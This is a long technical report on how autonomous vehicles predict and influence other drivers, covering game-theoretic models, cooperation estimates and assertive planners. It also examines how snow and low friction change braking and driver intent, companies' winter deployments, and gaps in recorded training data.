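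Game theory describes choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys planners that treat traffic this way. Each driver has a payoff for every combination of actions. In a Nash equilibrium, neither driver can do better by changing only their own action.

Suppose the driverless car and one other car have both stopped at the crossroads. Each cell of the table gives the driverless car's delay in seconds, followed by the other car's. A crash counts as 1,000 seconds.

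| | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car goes | −1,000, −1,000 | 0, −3 |
| Driverless car yields | −3, 0 | −5, −5 |

If the driverless car goes and the other driver yields, the outcome is an equilibrium, because neither has a reason to change their choice alone. The driverless car would lose 5 seconds if it yielded too, and the other driver would crash if they went too. For the same reasons, it is also an equilibrium if the driverless car yields and the other driver goes. Both outcomes are safe and efficient, but the payoffs don't determine which one the drivers should choose.

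The game has one more equilibrium, in which each driver goes at random with a probability of about 0.5%. Both then yield 99% of the time, and each loses about 5 seconds on average, more than a driver would lose by letting the other go. This outcome resembles the hesitation that Brown filmed at four-way stops.

A legal rule can settle which driver yields, if both drivers interpret it the same way. Moving first can also settle it. In a Stackelberg game, one driver acts and the other responds. Once the first car has visibly set off, the second driver's best response is to yield, so a planner has a reason to start early and clearly. This also creates a new crash risk, because a planner that treats its own car as the leader will predict a response from a driver who may not have seen the car move, or who believes that they went first.

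These models assume that people weigh payoffs sensibly, but tired or distracted drivers may not. Lin and Tian mention level-k reasoning as an alternative that assumes less. A level-0 driver might just go. A level-1 driver expects this and yields, and a level-2 driver expects the other to yield and goes. Two level-1 drivers will both wait and two level-2 drivers will both pull out, so the planner has to estimate the other driver's level.

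Another approach assumes that drivers are more likely, but not certain, to choose the action with the highest payoff. The planner gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff to the driver. If yielding is worth 2 units more than going, the driver yields with a probability of 88%; if it is worth 5 more, the probability is 99.3%. This allows for small misjudgements, but it doesn't describe a driver who is looking at a phone and not reacting to the other car. The planner therefore also needs to consider the possibility that the driver hasn't noticed the autonomous vehicle.

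### Estimating how cooperative a driver is

An entirely selfish oncoming driver with priority would never brake for somebody turning left, but many people do. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, represent this with a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle φ that sets how much a driver values their own reward, *r*₁, against another person's, *r*₂:

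utility = r₁ cos φ + r₂ sin φ

At 0 degrees, drivers care only about their own reward. At 45 degrees, which psychologists call prosocial, they give their own reward and the other driver's equal weight. At −45 degrees, they are competitive and try to get more than the other driver.

Suppose braking for the turning car leaves the oncoming driver 2 units worse off and the car 10 units better off. Braking then has the higher utility for any driver whose angle is above 11 degrees. If braking leaves the driver 8 units worse off, perhaps because a lorry is close behind, the angle has to exceed 39 degrees. A driver at 25 degrees would yield in the first case but not the second, so the planner needs an estimate of the driver's loss as well as the angle.

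To estimate the angle, the software calculates the path a driver would take at each of several angles, then compares these paths with what the driver has actually done. It bases its next prediction on the angle whose path fits best.

Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. Compared with a model that predicted each car separately, their method reduced the mean squared error in position by about 25%. Modeling the drivers as purely selfish players in a game reduced it by only 5%. Giving all drivers the single best fixed angle raised the reduction to 18%, and estimating each driver's angle as they moved raised it to about 25%. Most of the gain came from dropping the assumption of selfishness, and less from distinguishing between drivers. A 25% reduction in squared error corresponds to a reduction of only about 13% in the typical distance between predicted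 and actual positions.

The method also handled unprotected left turns, but only in simulation. The test on merges didn't measure how often it correctly predicted yielding. The estimated angle can also overstate a driver's generosity if the driver slowed for an unrelated reason.

### Planning to change what other drivers do

Software that can predict how people will respond to the car can choose its actions based on the responses they will produce. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built such a planner in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They modeled the human driver as pursuing a reward, which they estimated from examples of human driving. For each action the car might take, the planner calculates the response that would maximize the human's reward. It then chooses the action that, combined with that response, gives the best result for the car.

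In one example from Sadigh and colleagues, a car that models a human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, while a car that predicts the driver will brake merges in front. Their planner also had the car block two lanes to make a driver move into a third, and back up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these moves as signals. The researchers report that people in their user study tended to respond as intended.

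The same calculation that makes a car reverse a little to let somebody go also makes it cut in front of people to slow them down. Reversing is courteous and could end a standoff in which both drivers are waiting, but cutting in is harder to defend. The difference lies in the reward that the engineers give the car. If the reward counts only the car's own progress, delaying other people carries no penalty. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, accept that the traditional approach of staying out of everyone's way is physically safe, but object that it makes cars defensive and hard for other drivers to interpret.

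Trautman warned against planners that condition their predictions of people's movements on the robot's path such that everyone gives way to it. He thought such a robot would be "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. Sadigh and colleagues' planner is less crude, because it predicts that people will give way only if their estimated reward favours it. But it computes the driver's response to the car's whole planned action, as though the driver could see the plan. A real driver sees only the car's movement so far, and may brake later than the planner predicts.

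The planner could also influence people to learn about them. Sadigh and colleagues add a reward for reducing the entropy of the car's belief, a measure of how uncertain it is. In the inching example, a 73% chance of yielding has an entropy of 0.84 bits, which falls to nearly zero once the driver has stopped. The engineer has to weight this reward against the reward for making progress. If the weight is too high, the car will test people when it doesn't need to.

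### Cautious cars and pushy ones

In the go-or-yield game, a driver who knows that the other car will always yield should always go. Schwarting and colleagues argue that conservative driving lets aggressive drivers take advantage of autonomous vehicles in this way. Yielding once delays the autonomous vehicle by only 3 seconds. But in a stream of traffic, each following driver can also go first, until the vehicle is again waiting for a gap of 7 seconds.

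Schwarting and colleagues also cite an analysis of crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California. In 57% of them, a human driver had rear-ended the autonomous vehicle, often because it did something the driver didn't expect. The figure is from 2019 or earlier, so it reflects software that companies have since replaced. It is also a share of crashes, so it doesn't show how often these vehicles crash, and their caution may have prevented worse collisions. Even so, it suggests that a car can endanger people by hesitating.

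A bolder planner has its own risks, which are lowest when the car edges forward slowly enough to stop before entering another driver's path if that driver doesn't yield. With a response time of half a second and braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car moving at 1 metre a second stops within about 0.7 metres. At 3 metres a second it needs 3 metres, which may already put it in the oncoming lane. The robotaxi that stopped partway across eight lanes in 2026 had already gone too far to yield by stopping.

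Assertive driving also moves delay from one person to another. In the gap example, cooperation saves the turning car nearly 17 seconds on average. If the driver who makes room and five others behind each lose 3 seconds, they lose 18 seconds in total. A company whose passengers pay for quick trips has an incentive to ignore that loss, and the mathematics allows it to. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that giving the autonomous car a prosocial angle, which would make it count other people's delay as heavily as its own, may be desirable. They also suggest that the car could become more competitive when merging. Because these settings affect who waits, regulators could ask companies which values they use and in which situations.

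The case for some assertiveness is strongest in cities where motorcycles and cars share the road without keeping to lanes, as in much of South and Southeast Asia. Suppose that motorcycles, like the cars, arrive at random every 3 seconds on average. The average gap then falls to 1.5 seconds, and a car that needs 7 seconds rejects about 105 gaps before it can turn. If 4 seconds is enough, it rejects about 13. Waiting for a natural gap is hardly practical there, so the car has to rely on people making room.

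That traffic also differs most from what these planners assume. Kollarčík and Hanzálek's software places every vehicle on one of a few mapped paths and rules out lane changes, but a motorcycle weaving between cars doesn't follow such a path. Schwarting and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences on one Californian highway. In Jakarta or Delhi, edging into a stream of motorcycles may be normal and cause no resentment, and other drivers may take a 4-second gap as an invitation to enter. A company would need to measure how local drivers respond before letting a planner depend on those responses, and it couldn't do so from recordings of cars that always waited.

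## What snow and heavy weather change

A car that edges into a short gap relies on the oncoming driver to brake. In the left-turn example, that driver had to slow at about 1.4 metres per second squared, less than half the rate of firm braking. On packed snow that allows at most 2 metres per second squared, the same braking would use about 70% of the available grip, and smooth ice may not provide enough grip for it.

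Snow degrades sensor data, hides paint and kerbs, lowers road friction, and changes how people drive. Better hardware and maps can help with the sensors and the hidden paint. Friction and human behaviour are harder to deal with, because they change both what an autonomous vehicle can infer about another driver from the car's movements and what that driver can do.

### Sensors, paint and kerbs

Snow-covered objects can be hard to detect, and cameras and other sensors sometimes work poorly in snow (Hughes, *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, 2026). The experts in that article think more training data and time can solve these problems. In Eden Prairie, Minnesota, May Mobility has people drive its partly autonomous vans below 0°F (−18°C) because the sensors aren't rated for lower temperatures (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Waymo is coming. How will robocars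 deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?*, 2026). In other bad weather, such as fog, sensors can do better than human eyes because radar and lidar can still measure the distance to a car ahead.

Poor sensing gives the prediction software a shorter and noisier record of the other car's movements. If snow cuts the detection range from 90 metres to 45, the software loses four seconds of tracking for a car approaching a junction at 40 kilometres an hour (25 miles an hour). If speed measurements are off by 1 metre a second, a driver who has slowed from 11 metres a second to 10 may look the same as one who hasn't slowed at all. Snow can also cover the other car's turn signals. It can cover part of the windscreen too, so the software should allow for a higher chance that the driver hasn't seen the driverless car.

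A stored map makes up for some of the lane markings hidden by snow, but the car still has to work out where it is on that map. Mark Schmelzle, a May Mobility engineer, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that he usually takes over from the software because the van has trouble determining its exact position. Snow makes this harder because the edges of snowbanks, unlike those of buildings, move. A car that locates itself partly by the kerbs may find a snowbank there that wasn't present a week earlier.

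### Meaning to stop and being unable to

The shortest distance in which a car can stop on a level road is

v² / (2μg)

Here *v* is its speed, *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared and *μ* is the friction coefficient, the tyres' maximum grip as a fraction of the weight on them. The surfaces in this table are rough examples because the friction of snow and ice varies a lot.

| Friction | Example of surface | Braking distance from 40 km/h | From 24 km/h |
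|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Dry asphalt | 9 m | 3 m |
| 0.3 | Packed snow | 21 m | 8 m |
| 0.2 | Slippery snow or rough ice | 31 m | 11 m |
| 0.1 | Smooth ice | 63 m | 23 m |

These distances don't include the driver's reaction time. If the second driver at the crossroads takes one second to react, the car travels another 11 metres before it begins to slow. On dry asphalt, the driver can still stop in time if the car is 20 metres from the crossing point when the driver notices the driverless car. At a friction of 0.2, the car has to be almost 43 metres from that point. It started at 45 metres, so the driver has about 0.2 seconds to notice the driverless car.

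In snow, a driver may intend to stop but be unable to, so the software has to predict the intention and the outcome separately. Predicting the outcome requires an estimate of friction. Suppose a driver who means to yield will start braking 30 metres from the crossing point. There is an 80% chance that the coefficient of friction is 0.3, in which case the car stops in 21 metres. There is a 20% chance that it is 0.15, in which case the car needs 42 metres and slides into the crossing at about 21 kilometres an hour.

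A car that slides into the intersection on snow moves through it more slowly than one whose driver chose to go. It takes four seconds to cover the first 12 metres past the crossing point, compared with about one second for the other car. It then stops, perhaps still blocking the intersection. Its driver may also have little ability to steer while braking, because both use the tyres' limited grip. A planner that predicts only that the other car will enter could misjudge how long to keep clear.

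The driverless car can estimate friction from how its own wheels respond when it brakes, but another car may have less grip because it has worn summer tyres or is on a patch where traffic has polished the snow into ice. Slope also affects braking distance. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, a car braking from 40 km/h stops in about 31 metres on a level road and about 42 metres on a 5% downhill, roughly the distance it would need on a level road with a coefficient of 0.15.

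A driverless car's choices can turn a safe encounter into one where the other driver cannot brake hard enough. If it pulls out when the other car is 30 metres away, that driver has to brake at about 2 metres per second squared. This is mild braking on a dry road, but at a friction coefficient of 0.2 it is slightly more than the tyres can deliver, even if the driver reacts instantly. Software that allows the car to make other drivers brake at 2 metres per second squared needs a lower limit in winter.

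### When slowing down means less

Low friction also gives drivers who do not intend to yield a reason to slow down. They may be testing the brakes or driving slowly along the whole street. In summer, people might take a right turn with a radius of 8 metres at 14 kilometres an hour. At a friction coefficient of 0.2, that speed would use all the available grip, and a driver who wants to use only half of it has to slow to about 10 kilometres an hour.

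In the original calculation of whether the second driver would yield, 80% of drivers who meant to yield slowed down, compared with 30% of those who meant to go. Seeing the car slow raised the probability of yielding from 50% to 73%. If 70% of the drivers who mean to go also slow down in snow, the probability becomes:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.53

This is barely better than the starting estimate. Even if snow also makes yielding drivers more careful, so that 95% of them slow down, the probability rises to only 58%.

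The friction estimate can now be added. There is a 47% chance that the driver intends to go, and a 20% chance that a driver who intends to yield can't stop in time. The total probability that the car enters the crossing is:

0.467 + 0.533 × 0.2 = 0.573

On the dry street, the chance that the other car would be in the autonomous vehicle's way was 27%, assuming that everyone who meant to stop could. In snow, the chance is more than twice as high, even when the other car is seen slowing down on its approach just as it was on the dry street.

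Software can recover some of this information by comparing the driver with others on the same street that day. If most cars have been approaching the corner at 24 kilometres an hour, slowing to 24 is weak evidence that a driver means to yield, but slowing well below that may be stronger evidence. Suppose that, among drivers who have already slowed, 60% of those who mean to yield then drop below 12 kilometres an hour, compared with 10% of those who mean to go. Seeing a driver drop below 12 would raise the probability that the driver means to yield from 53% to 87%. The driver might still be unable to stop, though at 12 kilometres an hour the car needs less than 3 metres to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.2.

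While it waits for this evidence, the driverless car must still be able to stop before the crossing point. If it is 45 metres away and travelling at 40 kilometres an hour on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.2, it must brake within about 1.2 seconds. At 24 kilometres an hour, it can wait about 5 seconds. Arriving slowly is therefore more useful in snow than on a dry street. However, the other driver can infer less about the car's plans from its low speed, because that driver expects everyone to be slow in snow.

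### Measured driving on ice and snow

In Rakha, Zohdy and colleagues (2010), in *Microscopic Analysis of Traffic Flow in Inclement Weather*, the evidence on icy roads comes from a test track in Hokkaido, northern Japan. Ten people drove in a line on a dry surface in October 2000, and four did so on ice in December 2001. GPS receivers recorded each car's position and speed every tenth of a second. The researchers then fitted a car-following model, which relates a driver's speed to the space ahead, to the recordings. The averages were:

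| | Dry | Icy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on a clear road | 84 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Maximum flow in one lane | 2,064 cars an hour | 1,106 cars an hour |
| Time between cars at maximum flow | 1.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Reaction time when following | 2.6 s | 3.0 s |

The time between cars is one hour divided by the flow. The researchers told the lead driver to follow slower speed patterns on ice, which probably lowered the estimate for clear-road speed. Reaction times were longer on ice, but the road surface had no significant effect on them once a regression accounted for clear-road speed, so ice itself may not have made people slower to respond. Rakha and colleagues suggest that drivers had less need to react quickly because they were driving more slowly and farther apart.

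Even if the 28% reduction in speed is accurate, it doesn't make up for the loss of grip. When friction falls from 0.7 to 0.2, a driver has to cut speed by about 47% to keep the same braking distance. A city driver who slows by 28%, from 40 to 29 kilometres an hour, needs 16 metres to brake to a stop, compared with 9 metres at the original speed and friction. This driver is careful by ordinary standards but can still slide past a stop line. The extra space drivers leave behind the car in front doesn't protect them from a car crossing their path.

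The longer headways can also mislead a predictor. A gap of 3.3 seconds, which on a dry road may mean that a driver has dropped back to let somebody in, was average on the Hokkaido ice. Headways also varied more on ice, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 2.9 to 3.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 to 2.0 on the dry track. The experiment had only four drivers, all men, so it is better evidence that headways become longer and more varied on ice than it is of exact figures for a city fleet.

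Zohdy, Rakha and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of Inclement Weather on Left-Turn Gap Acceptance Behavior of Drivers*, studied unprotected left turns at a right-angled junction in Christiansburg, Virginia. Cameras and a weather station recorded the turns over six months, including the winter of 2009–10. The researchers sorted 11,114 gaps in oncoming traffic, of which drivers accepted 1,176, into six combinations of precipitation and road surface. They then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no choice, to compare the gaps drivers wanted under each combination.

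At the junction studied, drivers were more cautious in falling snow than in rain. But they wanted larger gaps in oncoming traffic when the road was wet than when it was snowy or icy, and the smallest gaps when it was dry. The gaps therefore didn't consistently grow as the road got slipperier. Perhaps people who choose to drive on snow are more used to it, or slow oncoming traffic looked safe enough to turn across. The data don't distinguish between these explanations. A model with a single bad-weather setting that makes every driver more cautious as the road gets slipperier would mispredict the gaps drivers wanted at this junction.

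People also wanted longer gaps when they had farther to travel to clear the oncoming lane. Snow could make the crossing take longer. If a car can accelerate only half as hard from a standstill, a five-second turn takes about seven seconds. A driver who accepts a familiar gap out of habit may still be in the oncoming lane when the next car, possibly a driverless one, arrives.

Slower starts also affect queues at traffic lights. Hirose, Mehran and Pani's *Investigating Combined Impact of Adverse Road-Weather Conditions and Heavy Vehicles* uses video of more than 2,000 signal cycles at two junctions in Winnipeg, Canada, to study headways, the time between cars leaving a queue. It describes driving in adverse conditions as more cautious, with longer headways and a significant loss of capacity. It also cites earlier findings that the size of the effect depends on how many heavy vehicles are in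 the traffic. A driverless car therefore shouldn't assume that a queue behind a lorry will move off at the same rate as a queue of cars, or that a slow start means a driver is giving way.

Engineers may want to simulate such situations, but the results can depend on the simulator. When Rakha and colleagues added the effects of rain and snow to two commercial traffic simulators, the weather changed traffic significantly in one and not in the other. They concluded that the work needed checking against field data. A planner that copes with simulated snow may have practised with simulated drivers who behave as they would in clear weather.

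### Ruts and snowbanks

These studies concern speed and timing, but snow also changes how far from the centre of the street people drive. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver*, a company post from October 2025, lists tyre tracks as one of several winter road conditions. On a 7-metre street with one lane each way, the middle of each lane is 1.75 metres from the centre of the road. If traffic has worn a single pair of ruts down the middle of the street, every car is about 1.75 metres from the centre of its mapped lane, and a learned predictor may rate the path everyone is taking as unlikely.

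In the report's snowy street, an oncoming car is 60 metres away in those ruts. If both cars are travelling at 40 kilometres an hour and the friction coefficient is 0.2, they need about 63 metres between them to stop, so they would collide even if both braked immediately. At 29 kilometres an hour, they need 33 metres, or 49 if each driver takes a second to react, so they can stop in time. One car still has to leave the ruts to let the other pass.

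The software has to estimate who will move over and how soon. When an oncoming driver turns the wheel to give way, the sides of a rut in the snow can hold the tyres, so the car may keep heading for the driverless car for a moment. Low friction can also change what a driver intends to do. On an uphill street, for example, a driver might choose not to stop for fear of being unable to start again.

A simple remedy is to let recent traffic override the map. If the last ten cars all used the middle of the street, the predictor can treat their average path as a temporary lane. This works only when there is enough traffic to follow, and a quiet street may have no tracks yet after fresh snow. Waymo says in a post that its software draws inferences from other road users and adapts to blocked roads and changing surfaces, but the post doesn't give a method.

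Snowbanks can turn a two-way street into a single lane even where there are no ruts. If banks take a metre from each side of a 7-metre street, 5 metres remain, and two 2-metre-wide cars can pass with only 1 metre of total clearance between them and on either side. Many drivers would wait for the other car to come through, although the map still shows two lanes, in which neither car would need to stop. At a corner, a high bank can also hide an approaching car until it is too close to stop on ice.

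### What the companies claim

Waymo has said more about winter than the other operators covered here, but nearly all of the evidence comes from Waymo itself. According to Waymo, its cars have driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, regularly in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It says that its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and that the car adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low traction. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. Each car also gathers weather data to share with other Waymo cars in the city.

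Sharing traction measurements could help robotaxis predict other drivers. If one robotaxi slips at a corner, the next can allow for the possibility that a human driver will slide through the same corner and hit it, even if it brakes correctly for the conditions. The post describes adjustments to Waymo's own driving and gives no results for predicting other drivers on ice.

Waymo also tests in simulation and on closed courses, where engineers make the car lose traction. Its footage from the winter of 2025–26 shows cars in six places. Hunt (2026), writing for PhillyVoice, noted that the Philadelphia street in the video was freshly ploughed and that conditions were tougher in the clips from New York, Denver and Detroit. The company told her that its cars could already identify snowbanks and drive around them, but that it was still refining where to pick people up and drop them off. A passenger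 who arrives beside a snowbank can press a button to make the car pull ahead. The footage is evidence that the cars can drive on slushy streets, but Waymo chose the clips, so they can't show how often something goes wrong.

Further tests have kept a person at the wheel. KUNR's *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification* (2026) reports that Waymo used a human safety driver when it returned to the Sierra that spring with its newest system. RedState, a partisan opinion site, reported that Alaska's governor welcomed the company to Fairbanks in November 2026 for what he called heavy-snow testing. Waymo said a specialist would be at the wheel there too. A local transport planner listed ice fog, snow berms and hidden pavement markings among the challenges. These conditions are harder than those in most cities, but Fairbanks has far less traffic than Chicago or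 New York, so success there would be better evidence about grip and sensing than about driving in dense city traffic.

WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had appeared in Detroit by November and that the company is relying on cameras alone to lower costs, whereas Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar. A camera-only car has no other kind of sensor to fall back on when snow blocks or blurs the image. Radar and lidar make it easier to measure what another car is doing, but predicting whether that car can stop remains a problem for both designs. Lidar can't measure the friction under the other car's tyres, though a camera may recognise a shiny patch of ice or snow-covered summer wheels.

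### Driverless service in December 2026

Waymo opened its Denver service to the public on 1 September 2026 (Blyn, 2026, *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver*). By November it had 60 vehicles covering 50 square miles, according to a city presentation described in Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. Denver gets far more snow than the company's earlier cities. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* gives Denver's average as about 56 inches (142 centimetres) a year, or 47 inches by the 30-year figure for the airport, compared with under 5 inches in Nashville.

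Waymo did not say at the launch whether the cars would drive in snow, according to TNW, and it was still testing in winter conditions in late November. Launching a public service in a snowy city therefore does not show that the service works in snow. In KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026), Berkeley professor Scott Moura said only "we'll see" when asked about Denver's bad weather and roadworks, although he finds the company's general safety record encouraging.

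Driverless service in Detroit is at an earlier stage. *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) reports that Waymo began testing there in October without anyone at the wheel, with rides only for employees and no date for a public launch. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla was carrying passengers only in Texas and Florida at the start of December, so its cars in Detroit were not yet a public service.

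Zoox is at an earlier stage with snow. People are manually driving its small Denver fleet to gather winter data, and the company has no plans to carry passengers there for now, according to CBS News' *Autonomous vehicle company Zoox training technology in Denver*. Accounts of what operators do during actual storms are rare. In one, people did all the driving in May Mobility's Minnesota vans during the snowstorm of 9 December 2025, though the vans drove themselves about 60% of the time overall.

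TNW reports that Waymo planned to begin mapping Munich in autumn 2026 for a service in late 2027. Munich has a snowier climate than most of Waymo's American cities and a different system for deciding when its cars may drive.

### Weather limits and pauses

An operational design domain can include a limit on any definable weather condition. An operator might exclude snowfall above a certain rate, visibility below a certain distance, or roads where its cars have measured friction below 0.3. The operator can apply snowfall and visibility limits to a whole city. A friction limit is harder to apply because friction can change within a block, and a car may detect ice only by driving onto it.

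In the European Union, these limits are part of a vehicle's approval. As TNW explains, Regulation 2022/1426 includes environmental restrictions in its definition of the operational design domain. When an automated vehicle reaches the boundary of that domain, it must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and reach a minimal risk condition. The company can't decide during a storm to operate the vehicle in deeper snow than the approval covers.

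Denver's officials have much less say. Under Colorado law, only the state can regulate automated driving, so the city can't issue permits for the vehicles or require data from them, according to Denver7. Denver therefore can't set its own snowfall limit. A city official said that Waymo had certified the technology's safety by checking a box, and that no public official had assessed it.

On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 in the morning after heavy rain flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that one robotaxi temporarily blocked a flooded San Francisco intersection and another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo told customers in its app that service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear", according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after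 robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

Five days later, Waymo stopped the service before the worst weather arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company cited forecasts of severe atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain), historic king tides and public safety advisories. Pausing early is safer because cars don't have to find somewhere to stop during a flood, but it also leaves people without a ride in some conditions the cars might have handled.

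The earlier floods explain some of this caution. Some of Waymo's cars had driven into floodwater in Texas, where the current washed one off a San Antonio street, and in May the company recalled almost 4,000 vehicles. It tightened its weather limits, according to the Los Angeles Times, and also paused service in five southern cities that month. By October, the company said it had fixed the problem, Texas Public Radio reports. The stalled cars in San Francisco don't disprove that, because refusing to enter deep water may be correct, even though a car that stops at a junction obstructs other traffic.

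Snow makes it harder to find a safe place to stop. Ploughs may have filled the parking spaces and hard shoulders with snow, leaving only the ruts that other cars use. If a robotaxi stops there and the friction coefficient is 0.2, a driver following at 40 kilometres an hour who takes one second to react needs about 43 metres to stop. According to TNW, Waymo has compared its cars' response to worsening weather with a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. To do the same in a snowstorm, the car needs to detect that conditions are becoming too severe for it to drive while it still has enough grip, and a clear enough road, to reach shelter.

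## Why recorded and labelled driving leaves gaps

Engineers rely largely on recordings of earlier driving to train prediction models, learned driving policies, and the software a robotaxi needs to judge how bad a snowstorm is getting and shelter in time. These recordings leave out several things that a car needs at an unmarked crossroads or on a snowy street, and more recording fills only some of these gaps.

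### Scenes that seldom occur

In *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, an interview for The Verge (Hawkins, 2025), Waymo's product lead for weather, Robert Chen, estimated that snowy conditions often made up less than 5% of the company's driving data, and rarer conditions only a fraction of a percent. Waymo reported that month that it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with over 100 million miles without a human driver. Snow's share has probably risen since then. In a March 2026 statement quoted by Westword, Waymo said the winter had brought heavy lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast.

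Rare scenes also have little influence on training, which normally reduces a network's average error over all its examples. Suppose that 1% of the examples are snowy and that errors are equally large in all weather. A change that halves the error in snow but raises it by 1% everywhere else makes the average about 0.5% worse, so training would not make that change. Engineers can train the network on its snowy scenes more often, but the repeats contain no new drivers or streets. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Hawkins that a person who sees a third of a snow-covered stop sign knows what it is, but software may not if it has never trained on partly hidden signs.

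Companies can also search their logs for rare scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this to build a public dataset for end-to-end driving. Waymo used hand-written rules and a language model to search for categories such as construction, cyclists and complex interactions at stop signs. In one set of logs covering 6.39 million miles, the search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of these, which left roughly 2,000 miles across all categories. A search like this mostly finds what somebody thought to look for, so it may miss two drivers who hesitate at an unmarked crossroads and then carry on without incident.

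### What the driver meant to do

If a car slides past a stop line in snow, the recording shows it entering the intersection, even though its driver was trying to stop. Software that labels each encounter by who entered first will group this driver with those who chose to go.

The same problem arises on dry roads. Suppose that in 100 recorded encounters at a crossroads, another car entered after the recording car. In 70 of them the other driver was giving way, and in 30 the driver was slowing for a parked van and hadn't noticed anyone. The label "yielded" matches the order of entry in all 100 cases. But if a driverless car arrives a second later than the recording car did, the 70 drivers who gave way will still wait, while the other 30 may not. A model trained on these labels could predict that all 100 would wait.

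People can label what they think each driver intended, but they are guessing from the recorded movements. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver at a T-junction who doesn't signal, so nobody can know which way the car will turn. The paper calls this data uncertainty. More recordings might establish that 60% of such drivers turn right, but we still wouldn't know which way this one will turn. Knowledge uncertainty, which comes from unfamiliar conditions, shrinks with more data. Better inputs can also reduce some data uncertainty, because a camera may show the driver's head turning when a track of positions does not.

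### One recorded future out of several

Where a snowbank narrows the street, one driver might wait and another might drive slowly past, and both choices could be reasonable. The recording contains only the choice that the driver made. If engineers score a policy by how far its path is from the recorded one, a sensible alternative counts as an error. Training a network to reduce that distance can also push it towards a path between the two, which may be worse than either.

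Xu and colleagues address this by having people rate several paths for Waymo's car. About half of the dataset's 4,021 segments are set aside for validation and testing, and in each of these, raters find the moment when the car has to make an important decision. An existing model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software reduces them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three, including at least one good one, and score each out of 10. They deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. They can deduct more if a path has several faults.

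A policy's own plan then earns points for being close to one of the three paths. If a path has a rating of *s*, the plan receives:

s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

Here *r* is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, measured sideways or lengthways, whichever gives the larger result. For a car that starts at 11 metres a second or faster, the permitted distances are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. These distances are halved at very low speeds. The plan receives the best of its three results at each of the two times, and the final score is the average, with a minimum of 4. For example, a plan that is 6 metres too far along a path rated 10 scores 3.2 at three seconds. If it is back within the limit at five seconds, it scores 10 at that time, and its final score is 6.6.

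These limits are generous for a crossroads. Suppose the best path stops 2 metres short of the crossing street and the plan stops 3 metres inside it. The 5-metre difference is within the five-second limit, so the plan can score a full 10 if it was also close enough after three seconds. Raters may have marked down another path for stopping there, but this wouldn't lower the plan's score, because only the best match counts. The limits also don't adjust for grip. In one snowy scene, a model took a rated left turn slightly too fast and lost points, but it would have lost the same number on dry asphalt.

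The rater score does measure something that displacement error misses. Across 19 entries to Waymo's public competition, the two measures were only mildly related. One entry, WayNet, had among the smallest displacement errors but a lower rater score than most. The six entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail had rater scores between 7.54 and 7.99. Poutine, which scored highest, was trained by reinforcement learning with the rater score as its reward. AutoVLA's reward was based on displacement error instead, and it scored 7.56. The two models also had different training data, so the reward may explain only part of the difference. Training on the rater score could also teach a model to exploit the score's weaknesses, such as the generous limits.

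### Moves that nobody made

Waymo's raters watch each proposed path alongside the recorded movements of everyone else on the road, which don't change in response to the path. If the path edges into a left turn earlier than the real car did, the oncoming car on the screen doesn't brake, even if its driver would have. A rater may therefore see a near miss in a turn that the two cars would have negotiated safely.

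Recordings of cars that did edge forward can be misleading too, because drivers choose when to try it. Suppose a driver is waiting to turn left in 100 recorded scenes. In 50 of them, the oncoming driver is already slowing to make room, and the turning driver edges forward in 40. In the other 50, the oncoming driver won't make room, and the turning driver edges forward in only 2. Since 40 of the 42 recorded attempts succeed, a model might learn that edging forward works 95% of the time, but a driverless car that edged forward in all 100 scenes would succeed in only 50.

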